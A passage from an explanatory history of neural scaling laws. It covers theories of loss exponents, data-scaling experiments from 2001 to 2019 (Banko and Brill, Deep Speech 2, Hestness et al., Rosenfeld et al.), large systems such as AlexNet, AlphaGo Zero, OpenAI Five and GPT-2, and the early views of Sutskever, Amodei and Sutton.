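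The scaling law follows from summing the frequencies of the skills a network has not learned. Once it has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss is proportional to this sum, which shrinks as n⁻ᵇ. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the exponent for parameters is b. When data is the limit, the network learns only the skills that appear often enough in its training examples. Skill n appears about m·n⁻⁽¹⁺ᵇ⁾ times in m examples, so the number learned grows only as m¹ᐟ⁽¹⁺ᵇ⁾, and the exponent for data is b/(1 + b).

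Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that fits these assumptions. It had 500 puzzles, and solving each one meant determining whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. Small networks learned to solve individual puzzles quite suddenly, roughly starting with the most common, while the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. This shows how abilities can appear abruptly without a visible jump in the loss curve.

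The evidence from real language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to require the same skill in a small language model. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory implied 1.08. Predictions for most tokens also improved gradually over several model sizes. The theory can accommodate this if each token depends on many skills, but that makes the theory harder to refute. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of skills from more basic assumptions and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

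The formula b/(1 + b) is always smaller than b, so loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters. But Sharma and Kaplan had noted that in almost all published measurements, loss fell slightly faster with data.

### Tests from 2026

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, removed the ingredients that each explanation needs. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by moving randomly along the links. The frequencies of points and steps follow no power law, and the points are only labels, with no obvious map to divide into cells. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next point. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A power law in the loss is therefore poor evidence for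 either mechanism, since it can arise without them.

The mechanisms might still explain why the exponents for language are so small. In a second experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on increasingly realistic text. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for text in which each token depended only on the one before, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.5 for real web pages. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) makes a similar mathematical point that the same learner produces qualitatively different curves when the statistics of its environment change.

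In another set of runs on web text, the exponents were about 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data. Given the exponent for parameters, the discrete-skill formula predicts 0.26 for data. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit, as Michaud and colleagues had, nearly halves the exponent. Correcting for this would bring the expected distribution of skills closer to the measured one. If the same correction applies to the 0.076 that Sharma and Kaplan used, their theory implies fewer than 30 dimensions for language, even further below the 90 or more they measured.

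The first successful calculation of a language exponent used neither picture. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, began with the noise in a coin estimate. A model trained on D tokens can detect a relationship between two tokens only if it is stronger than the sampling noise, which is about 1/√D. Relationships weaken with distance, roughly as n⁻ᵝ for tokens n places apart, so the model can use context only up to a distance of about D¹ᐟ⁽²ᵝ⁾. More context makes the next token easier to predict, with the remaining uncertainty falling as n⁻ᵞ. Combining the two gives an exponent for data of

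γ/(2β)

For a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted slope of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted slope was 0.141. The slopes of actual training curves matched both predictions within the margin of error over most of the range. No earlier theory had accurately predicted this slope for a modern language model trained on real text.

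The test covered only small datasets, whereas frontier models train on trillions of tokens. With so little data, the tested models learned to use only a few tens of tokens of context. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to measure γ with trained models, because counting every possible context is infeasible. Their formula therefore explains the slope of a curve once a good model exists, but does not quite predict it beforehand.

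### Where a trend stops

These theories make it unsurprising that loss follows a power law over a long range. Sharma and Kaplan argued that the range should be longest for data with many dimensions, because each doubling of resolution then takes an enormous increase in parameters. The long, shallow loss curves of language models fit this argument. But predicting where the power law ends requires knowing the irreducible loss and the true dimension of language, and nobody can measure either well.

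A trend could also bend before it reaches the floor. Sharma and Kaplan gave the example of data shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and thin in others. A small network improves by dividing the wide directions into smaller cells. The thin directions start to matter only once the cells are as small as the pancake is thick, and from there each improvement requires a larger increase in network size. This change could not be predicted from the earlier part of the curve. The trend could also bend if rare skills followed a different distribution from common ones. Steady improvement is not guaranteed in general either, since *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) includes cases in which a learner gets worse with more data.

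Early believers in scale could therefore cite theory for expecting a smooth curve, but not for predicting how steep it would be or how far it would continue. Explanations of the small exponents came after researchers had measured them, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still counted at least three rival accounts and described the causes as "poorly understood". Researchers had to train networks to find out how much ten times as much data would improve them.

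## Experiments with growing training sets, 2001 to 2019

Between 2001 and 2019, groups at Microsoft, Google, Baidu and MIT measured learning curves for practical tasks, mostly with far more data than Bell Labs had used. Error kept falling as training sets grew well beyond the sizes their fields considered normal, and by 2019 researchers could often predict the error of larger runs from smaller ones.

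### A billion words for a grammar checker

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill had a fixed amount of time to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft Research. They could modify its learning algorithm, look for a new one, or give it more sophisticated clues about each sentence. Before trying any of these, they checked what would happen if they trained an existing method on much more text.

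The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Given a sentence with the word hidden, the program has to pick the right one. Nobody had to label the training examples by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They tested on a million held-out words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Their four learners were simple. One was a perceptron, a single-layer predecessor of today's networks, and another only stored which words had appeared immediately before and after each choice.

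Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, up to a billion words. Increasing the text from a million words to a billion cut the error on "then" and "than" from 3.8 to 1.2 percent, and on "among" and "between" from 18.2 to 9.8 percent. If those errors followed power laws, the exponents would be about 0.16 and 0.09, but two points aren't enough to show that they did.

A companion paper, Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, compared five learners and found that the worst of them, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on a million. The ranking also changed with scale. The program that memorised neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Researchers routinely compared algorithms on a million words or fewer, so their comparisons were a poor guide to which algorithm would perform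 best with more text.

Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one learner still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, an informative word had never appeared in training, a problem that more text might fix. Avoiding another 42 percent required using more of the sentence than the program did, as in "It's like you're king of the hill." More text could not fix these errors for that program. A human reader gets them right, however, so they were not inherent to the task, and fixing them required a better model.

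The labels also had to be correct. Banko and Brill had a committee of classifiers, trained on a million words, label the rest of the text. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2 percent with 100 million words labelled this way, then fell back to 95.9 percent with 500 million. They advised researchers to put their effort into larger labelled collections and to worry less about comparing learning methods on small ones.

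### More data or cleverer models

In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, turned this advice into a general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They pointed to the word counts that Google had released in 2006, drawn from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and nobody had annotated it, but it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, and they thought its size outweighed these faults.

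Halevy and colleagues also offered a reason why some tasks had advanced faster than others. Translation and speech recognition are harder than sorting documents by topic, yet they had been the biggest successes of machine learning in language. People translate and transcribe every day for their own purposes, so large collections of inputs paired with correct outputs already existed. The best translation systems consisted mostly of enormous tables of memorised phrases, and used general rules only where these worked better than the stored phrases. The researchers concluded that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

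A model can be complex because it has many free parameters or because its design is elaborate, as KDnuggets' *Do We Need More Training Data or More Complex Models?* (2015) explains. The "simple" models that the Google researchers favoured had millions of specific features, so they were simple only in design. Their argument therefore supports large models with plain designs, which is close to the scaling bet.

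Unlike later believers in scale, Halevy and colleagues expected a threshold of sufficient data rather than steady improvement. Their example was a program that fills a hole in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. It worked poorly with thousands of pictures and quite well with millions. They thought that a billion or so examples would cover nearly all the distinctions people care about in many tasks. They also distrusted abstract representations that no existing word describes, which are the kind neural networks learn. Their essay drew on other people's results and contained no controlled experiment of its own.

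### Speech and images

*Deep Speech 2* (2015), by Dario Amodei and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu, extended this line of work to deep networks. Amodei's conclusions from speech recognition later contributed to his bet on much larger models. The group trained a speech recogniser with 68 million parameters on random samples of its English recordings, from 1 percent up to the full 12,000 hours. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

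| Hours of speech | Error, ordinary recordings | Error, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues described the relationship between data and error as a power law in which ten times as much data cuts the error by about 40 percent. On ordinary recordings, the second tenfold increase in data cut the error by 39 percent, but the first cut it by 53 percent. A pure power law would give the same percentage cut both times. A power law plus a constant fits much better. With an exponent of 0.46 and a constant of 5.6 percent, it comes within about 0.1 percentage points of all five measurements. The constant represents a floor, an error rate that more data alone would not reduce. Three adjustable numbers can fit five points fairly easily, so the fit is only weak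 evidence of a floor, but a network of fixed size should produce one. When the group trained networks of different sizes on the full dataset, the error fell from 10.6 percent with 18 million parameters to 7.8 percent with 100 million. Some of the apparent floor therefore probably came from the network's limited size rather than from the speech.

In computer vision, networks had grown for years while the standard dataset had not. Researchers in 2017 were still training on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories that dated from around 2011. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) instead used an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Software had assigned the labels, and about 20 percent of them were wrong.

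Sun and colleagues pretrained a 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 or 300 million of these images. They then trained it further on a smaller labelled dataset for another task, such as finding and outlining the objects in a photograph. On a standard test of object detection, the network scored 36.7 out of 100 after pretraining on all 300 million images, compared with 34.3 after pretraining on ImageNet. The scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. Switching from ImageNet to the larger collection helped bigger networks more, adding about 3 points for a 152-layer network but only 1.9 for a 50-layer one.

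That difference helps explain an older, more discouraging result. Another group had trained networks on 100 million Flickr photographs and found that detection stopped improving. Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because the group used smaller, older networks, although the Flickr labels were also noisier. Experimenters who don't also try larger networks can easily conclude that more data won't help when the network is what limits performance.

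Their figures probably understate the benefit of data too. A run took two months on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), so they had little chance to tune the settings, and they stopped after four passes through the images instead of the planned ten. They also checked whether the network was just recognising test pictures it had already seen. Thousands of test images had near-copies in the training set, but removing them barely changed the results.

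Sun and colleagues covered only a thirtyfold range of data, over which logarithmic gains are nearly impossible to distinguish from a power law. Suppose an error of 70 percent follows a power law, falling by 11 percent of its value with each tenfold increase in data. The first tenfold increase lowers the error by 7.7 points and the second by 6.9, so the gain per step is almost constant. A truly logarithmic gain also can't continue forever, because the score would eventually pass 100.

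### Four fields at once

Each of these experiments stayed within one field, so the pattern might have been a peculiarity of the task. Hestness and colleagues, also at Baidu, tested whether it was general by running the same procedure on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition:

1. They took a network design that had recently been among the best in its field and reproduced its published result.
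2. They shuffled its training data and made a series of subsets, each about twice as large as the last. The series spanned two to three orders of magnitude, starting in some cases from 0.1 percent of the data. One separate validation set served for every subset.
3. On the smallest subset, they tried many network sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.
4. For each larger subset they tried a range of larger networks, in most cases with different learning rates and batch sizes as well, and again kept the best.

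The project used about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest single runs took six weeks. Most of that effort went into searching for the best network at each dataset size, which earlier studies had skipped. The search matters because small networks stop improving early. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A curve through the best network at each size avoids these plateaus and shows how much more data helps when the network grows too.

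In every field the error fell as a power law over a long range. The right-hand column below shows the factor k by which the data must grow to halve the error. Since k⁻ᵇ = 1/2, k = 2¹ᐟᵇ.

| Task | Measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical theory | Error | 0.5 | 4× |
| Image classification | Loss | 0.35 | 7× |
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | 0.31 | 9× |
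| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.30 | 10× |
| German–English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.13 | 225× |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.09 | 1,600× |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.07 | 20,000× |

These multiples assume that the irreducible error is zero, and they would be larger if it were not. The largest word-prediction run used 40 percent of a billion-word dataset, and 20,000 times that is about 8 trillion words, eight times the web text behind Google's word counts of 2006. Frontier developers now train on trillions of tokens, but in 2017 this calculation gave researchers as much reason to lose hope as to invest. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly.

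The compute needed for training grows faster than the dataset. For word prediction, the size of the best network grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data, so ten times the data needed about five times the parameters. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, each tenfold increase in data takes roughly 50 times as much compute.

### Better designs moved the curve without tilting it

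Most surprisingly, Hestness and colleagues found that the loss of two different word-prediction networks, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, fell with almost exactly the same exponent. LSTMs read a text in order and carry a memory forward, while recurrent highway networks process each step quite differently. Two very different speech recognisers had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. In character prediction, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) lowered the whole curve by about 5 percent and left its slope nearly unchanged.

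Design still matters for language, because when the learning curve is shallow, it takes a lot more data to lower the loss even slightly. At an exponent of 0.094, a design that lowers loss by 5 percent has the same effect as training on about 1.7 times as much data. In this case, though, the networks trained with the better optimiser also needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. The result does mean that a design's proportional advantage stays the same as the data grow, whereas researchers might have hoped it would widen.

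If two designs have parallel curves, the one that does better on a small dataset will also do better on a large one, so researchers can choose between them without large training runs. Banko and Brill had found instead that the ranking of their learners changed as the text grew. The two results are compatible. The program that fell from near the top to the bottom used only the words immediately before and after each choice, which probably limited what it could gain from more text. But Hestness and colleagues compared only two or three designs for word prediction and speech recognition, and tested only one each for translation and image classification. These were too few to rule out a design with a steeper curve, and Hestness and colleagues called for research into finding one.

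The exponents are also less certain than they look in the table. They depend on how researchers score errors. If an image classifier gets credit when the right label is among its first five guesses, the exponent is 0.49, almost the classical value. They also depend on whether the network grows with the training set. Translation networks of fixed size gave exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 when the fit included a constant error term, whereas the curve for the best network at each training set size gave 0.13. Even that figure required extending the trend past the largest runs, whose errors had drifted above the line.

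That drift was common in all four fields, and how the group handled it is a weak point in the study. When large runs did worse than the power law predicted, the group blamed poor tuning and searched harder for better settings. The extra search usually closed much of the gap, which supports their diagnosis. But they searched hardest where results fell short of the power law, so the curves came out straight partly because the group expected them to.

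### Three regions of a learning curve

Hestness and colleagues based their three regions on these results: guessing, power-law improvement and irreducible error. The image classifiers clearly showed the first region. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, they were about as accurate as picking one of the 1,000 labels at random, so an experiment limited to that range would have suggested that more data didn't help.

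Mislabelled examples add to the irreducible error, but the group saw error level off there only in toy problems. None of the four real tasks reached that point, so the study couldn't show how far its power laws would continue. One suggested check was to measure how well people do at the same task with the same information, since a model that does worse than people presumably still has room to improve.

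The practical proposals would let a company estimate the data and compute needed to reach a target accuracy before paying for either. Chip designers could predict how much a faster processor would improve accuracy. Designers could even accept less precise arithmetic that made a given network worse, if the added speed allowed a larger network and dataset to make up for the loss.

### Predicting error from data and model size together

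A learning curve of this kind gives little information about a specific network, because it assumes that researchers have already found the best one at each size. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) avoided searching for the best network by fixing a rule for making a network wider and keeping all other settings constant. They trained every combination of several network sizes and several dataset sizes on six image datasets and three text datasets, with 42 to 49 combinations for each.

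For a fixed dataset, enlarging the network reduced the error along a power law until it levelled off, at a height that depended on the amount of data. More data for a fixed network had the same effect, with the plateau set by the network's size. The simplest formula that behaves in both ways is a sum. With m training examples and N parameters,

error = E + a·m⁻ᵖ + c·N⁻ʳ

The second term is the penalty for limited data and the third is the penalty for a limited network. As N grows with m fixed, the third term shrinks toward zero and the error approaches E + a·m⁻ᵖ. Rosenfeld and colleagues added a correction for very small networks and datasets, where the error can't exceed that of random guessing.

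They then tested whether they could predict the results of large runs from small ones. For ImageNet, they fitted the formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full 25.5 million parameters and at most an eighth of the images, then predicted the error of all the larger combinations. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5 percent of the measured error. For a transformer with 41 million parameters and a 100-million-word collection of Wikipedia text, the predictions were off by only 0.5 percent.

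The formula also answers a question about budgets. Compute is proportional to m times N, so a 1 percent increase in either costs the same. The cheapest way to reach a given error is therefore to balance the two until a 1 percent increase in either brings the same improvement, which happens when

p·a·m⁻ᵖ = r·c·N⁻ʳ

This is a general recipe for the compute-optimal split, published before anyone had applied the idea to very large language models.

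The test was good but slightly easier than a real forecast, because Rosenfeld and colleagues had already trained the large networks and chose the form of the equation after studying error patterns from the same experiments. Keeping all settings constant made the study feasible, but it left open whether the formula would hold when developers retune each network, as they do in practice. Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023), who work with small collections of medical images, note in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* that extrapolation errors grow when the curve is fitted to smaller datasets. They argue that forecasters should give a range of plausible curves instead of a single best one.

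### How far the evidence reached

By 2019 these experiments had given strong evidence that more data and larger networks help, and fairly strong evidence that the gain is predictable, but only within the ranges they measured. Sun and colleagues varied the data by a factor of 30, *Deep Speech 2* by 100, and Banko and Brill by 1,000. Someone who wanted to halve the loss of a word predictor had to assume that the trend would continue over a further 20,000-fold increase in data, which no one had tested. The networks were also small. The largest that Hestness and colleagues report had 193 million parameters, and they often ran out of GPU memory when training the largest networks on the largest datasets.

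The experiments also measured error on particular tasks rather than general ability. Nobody checked whether a network that predicted words better could also answer questions or do arithmetic. Sun and colleagues came closest when they found that one round of pretraining made a network better at classifying images, detecting and outlining objects, and estimating people's poses. This was evidence that scaling up training on one task improves results on others. But the network needed further training on labelled examples of every new task, and all the tasks involved the same kind of photograph.

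### Why few researchers changed course

In March 2018, a research blog called the paper by Hestness and colleagues a "really wonderful study" that could affect company strategies. Epoch AI writes that the modern study of scaling laws arguably started with this paper, but that such research became widely known and entered practice only later. In the 2021 thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld still described brute-force trial and error as the main tool for developing machine-learning systems.

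When Sun and colleagues asked other researchers, nearly all of them expected more data to help, with diminishing returns, but they spent their time on other things. A shared dataset of fixed size lets everyone compare algorithms fairly, and a new algorithm makes a publishable paper, so researchers had little incentive to enlarge the dataset. Years earlier, Banko and Brill had noticed that the average training set at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora did not grow between 1995 and 2000.

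The need for labels was a better reason for doubt, since most of the impressive curves came from tasks where people have to supply the right answers. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the grammatical labels on a billion words by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, though they hoped better tools could make it far cheaper. Predicting the next word needs no labels, so its training data could grow almost without limit, but it had the shallowest curve of any task Baidu measured. The people who later bet on language models had to believe that such a small exponent was worth pursuing because data were so plentiful, and that slightly better word prediction would lead to something useful.

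Even academics who believed that more data and compute would make better models could do little to act on that belief. Google had built its dataset of 300 million labelled images for internal use, and Baidu's own recordings made up 8,600 of the roughly 12,000 hours of speech used to train *Deep Speech 2*. Few university groups could use 50 years of GPU time to measure learning curves. Rosenfeld observed that rising costs were concentrating research in organisations that could afford it.

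## Large systems and the people who bet on them, 2012 to 2020

Few people changed their plans because of a learning curve. A handful of unusually large systems did far more to persuade researchers, although they were worse evidence for the value of scale. Their builders also changed anything else that might help, so nobody could say afterwards exactly how much of the gain came from size.

| System | Task | Scale of training |
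|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Naming the object in a photograph | 60 million parameters, 1.2 million images, two GPUs for five to six days |
| Sequence-to-sequence model (2014) | Translating English into French | 384 million parameters, 12 million sentence pairs, eight GPUs for about ten days |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Playing Go | 29 million games against itself in 40 days |
| GPT-1 (2018) | Predicting text, then answering questions about it | 117 million parameters, about 7,000 books, eight GPUs for a month |
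| OpenAI Five (2018–19) | Playing the team video game Dota 2 | 159 million parameters, about 45,000 years of play in ten months |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Predicting text | Up to 1.5 billion parameters, 8 million web pages |

Ilya Sutskever, later the chief scientist of OpenAI, co-authored the papers on all of these systems except AlphaGo Zero. He saw the pattern earlier and more closely than almost anyone, but the systems were not independent tests of it, because he repeatedly helped choose what to try.

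### Photographs and translation

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a program had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, missed 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images, but a single network trained without the extra images still missed only about 18 percent of the time. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of a computer like the Toronto team's at about $1,500.

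Bell Labs had used the same basic design, a convolutional network, to read digits two decades earlier. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), the three researchers wrote that faster GPUs and bigger datasets should be enough to improve their results further. But the same hardware would have achieved less without two changes they had made besides increasing the size. A simpler rule for when artificial neurons respond made a small test network learn about six times faster, and dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, kept the large network from memorising its images.

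Size alone did not make a network influential that year. A Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The network had about a billion parameters, well over ten times as many as AlexNet, and became famous because one of its neurons responded to cats. But it learned mostly without labels, by reconstructing its input, and researchers followed AlexNet instead.

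Two years later Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all at Google, applied large networks to translation in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). One LSTM read the English sentence and compressed it into a list of numbers, and a second LSTM wrote the French sentence from that list. Five such models together scored 34.8 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while a conventional system built from tables of phrases scored 33.3. The best system of the time scored 37.0, but coming that close was impressive for a network with almost no built-in knowledge of language.

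Here too a simple trick mattered a lot. Reversing the order of the English input words raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6, a gain about three times the final margin over the phrase tables. Sutskever and his colleagues suspected that reversal helped because it put the first words of the two sentences close together, which made them easier to connect during training. Adding layers also helped, each one lowering perplexity by nearly 10 percent.

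When Sutskever presented this work at the NIPS conference in December 2014, he made a much more general argument that some large ten-layer network should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so the brain can take only about ten sequential steps in that time, as many as a ten-layer network. Training on enough examples should then find the right network. On his closing slide, he wrote that success was "guaranteed" with a large dataset and a very big network. He showed the slide again in 2024, when the paper won an award.

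The last step of the argument is weak, because a suitable network can exist without training being able to find it. Sutskever's evidence was that training had worked on the tasks he had tried. The argument was also narrower than the slogan, since it covered quick perception and tasks with plenty of examples. It offered no reason to expect a network to plan a project or prove a theorem.

### Learning from games

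Games seemed to remove the need for human examples, because a program can generate its own by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and saw no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat a stronger version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11.

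Better design accounted for a large part of the improvement. When the DeepMind team tested the design separately, a newer type of network added about 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and using one network to both choose moves and judge positions added roughly another 600. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97 percent of games. Believers in scale tended to point to the enormous amount of self-play, and Branwen captioned the network's diagram with a joke about stacking more layers.

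OpenAI Five was a closer test of whether an existing method would keep working at a larger scale. Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other for about 45 minutes, and a player sees only part of the map. OpenAI's researchers had expected such long games to require a new kind of algorithm that plans at several levels, but they ran a standard reinforcement-learning method on far more computers. The system lost to professionals in August 2018. The version that beat the world champions in April 2019 had trained on about eight times as much compute in total. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described waiting for progress to stop, but said "we never seemed to hit a wall."

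The team had also enlarged the network and revised its inputs, so the August and April versions differed in more than training time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a new network, trained from scratch with the final design, won 98 percent of its games against the version that had beaten the champions. The new network used only about a fifth as much compute, which suggests that much of the original compute had gone into working out the design.

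### Alec Radford's language models

In 2017 the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford, with Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Through this training alone, without labels marking which reviews were favourable, one of the network's units came to track whether a review was favourable. After a small amount of further training on labelled examples, the network beat the previous record on a standard test of sentiment.

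GPT-1 repeated this with a transformer and a collection of unpublished books. The model first learned to predict text, then trained briefly on each new task. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018) reports record scores on 9 of the 12 tasks tried. Radford and his colleagues measured the effects of pretraining and architecture, and pretraining mattered more. Skipping it lowered the average score by about 15 percent, while replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6 points.

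The group came much closer to a controlled experiment with GPT-2, announced in February 2019. They trained four sizes of essentially the same design on the same web pages, then tested them on other texts without further training. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, a word that makes sense only with the earlier sentences. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, which the researchers had excluded from the training data.

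| Parameters | LAMBADA, last word correct | WikiText-103, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 17.5 |

Since loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the last column also shows whether the gains were shrinking. Each doubling in size lowered the loss by about 0.23 between the first two models, 0.16 between the next two and 0.23 between the last two. The gains showed no sign of running out, although four points are too few to fit a reliable curve. The largest model set records on seven of eight language-modelling tests, and Radford and colleagues noted in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that it could still have learned more from its training text.

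"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-2, made modest claims about the model. When summarising news articles, GPT-2 did barely better than picking three sentences from the article at random. It answered only about 4 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, though that was over five times as many as the smallest model answered. The paper described GPT-2's performance without task-specific training as far from usable in practice. OpenAI nevertheless held back the largest model for nine months, citing possible misuse.

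Radford gave few interviews, so the best evidence of his views is what he built. From 2017 on, he kept training models to predict text, making the models larger and the text more varied. That fits a belief in scale, but it doesn't show that he expected scale to lead to human-level ability.

Dario Amodei, who had moved from Baidu to Google and then to OpenAI, closely followed the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei*), he said that models trained on a narrow range of text did not do well on other kinds until they were trained on a broad sample of the internet. He remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, a crude version of a statistical method nobody had taught it. If he is right about the cause, the GPT-2 result owes as much to the variety of its data as to its size.

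### What the believers wrote and what they remember

Emails written at the time show less confidence than the 2014 slide. OpenAI (2024) published many of them that December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while Musk, a co-founder, was suing the company. OpenAI chose which emails to include and redacted parts of them.

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that AI was still missing key ideas. Large computer clusters were well worth having, he wrote, but they played a "less important role" than the talented people who came up with ideas. He added that the field was doing "pretty badly with language". By June 2017, he attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. His emphasis had changed partly because researchers had recently learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs. Before that, a company with more machines than a university could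 run more experiments, but not much larger ones.

His fullest statement is an email from July 2017, in which he argued that the simplest early ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He observed that breakthroughs usually came from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because people lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model if training would finish sooner. He concluded that faster hardware would make new breakthroughs possible. AlexNet and the translation model roughly fit this rule, but GPT-1 took a month and OpenAI Five took ten months.

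The same email lists abilities that nobody knew how to build, such as applying what a system learned about one thing to another, or adapting to unfamiliar situations. Sutskever expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware, much as physicists learn more with a bigger accelerator. This view is the weak scaling hypothesis, though later admirers often credit him with the strong one, which he may have come to hold. By the summer of 2019, as quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he was telling people to give a network compute and data and "it will do amazing things".

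Amodei's best-known early statement is a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". By his own account, its main point was that clever new methods matter little compared with seven things:

1. the amount of compute;
2. the amount of data;
3. the quality and breadth of the data;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep improving the model at any scale; and
6. two conditions, counted separately, that keep the numbers inside the network stable.

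The memo covered robotics, games and reasoning as well as language. It was broader than a bet on size, and it resembles the list of ingredients that *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gave years later. But Amodei, whose company depends on the idea, was describing the memo to Patel from memory about nine years afterwards. He dated it to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018, so one of the two details is wrong.

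He also remembered being much less certain than the memo's title suggests. When he saw language models scale in 2019, he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that the trend would lead where he hoped, far higher than most people would have said. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he dated the discovery to 2019 and 2020 and shared the credit with colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him. These accounts can fit together if he first held a general belief and later found specific evidence for it in language. He had picked up some of that belief from others. In 2023 he recalled Sutskever telling him, soon after they met, that the models "just want to learn".

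### The Bitter Lesson

The most influential written argument came from Richard Sutton, a Canadian-based pioneer of reinforcement learning who was outside the laboratories' inner circles. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay published in March 2019, he concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

He described a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and someone makes a breakthrough with a search or learning method that uses a great deal of it. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs full of chess knowledge, and the same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written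 knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge and more on computation. Vision researchers gave up their hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

Sutton thought researchers kept making the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems because they plan as if the available computing power were fixed. During the few years a project lasts, adding that knowledge may be the best way to improve a system, and it looks like wasted effort only over a longer period.

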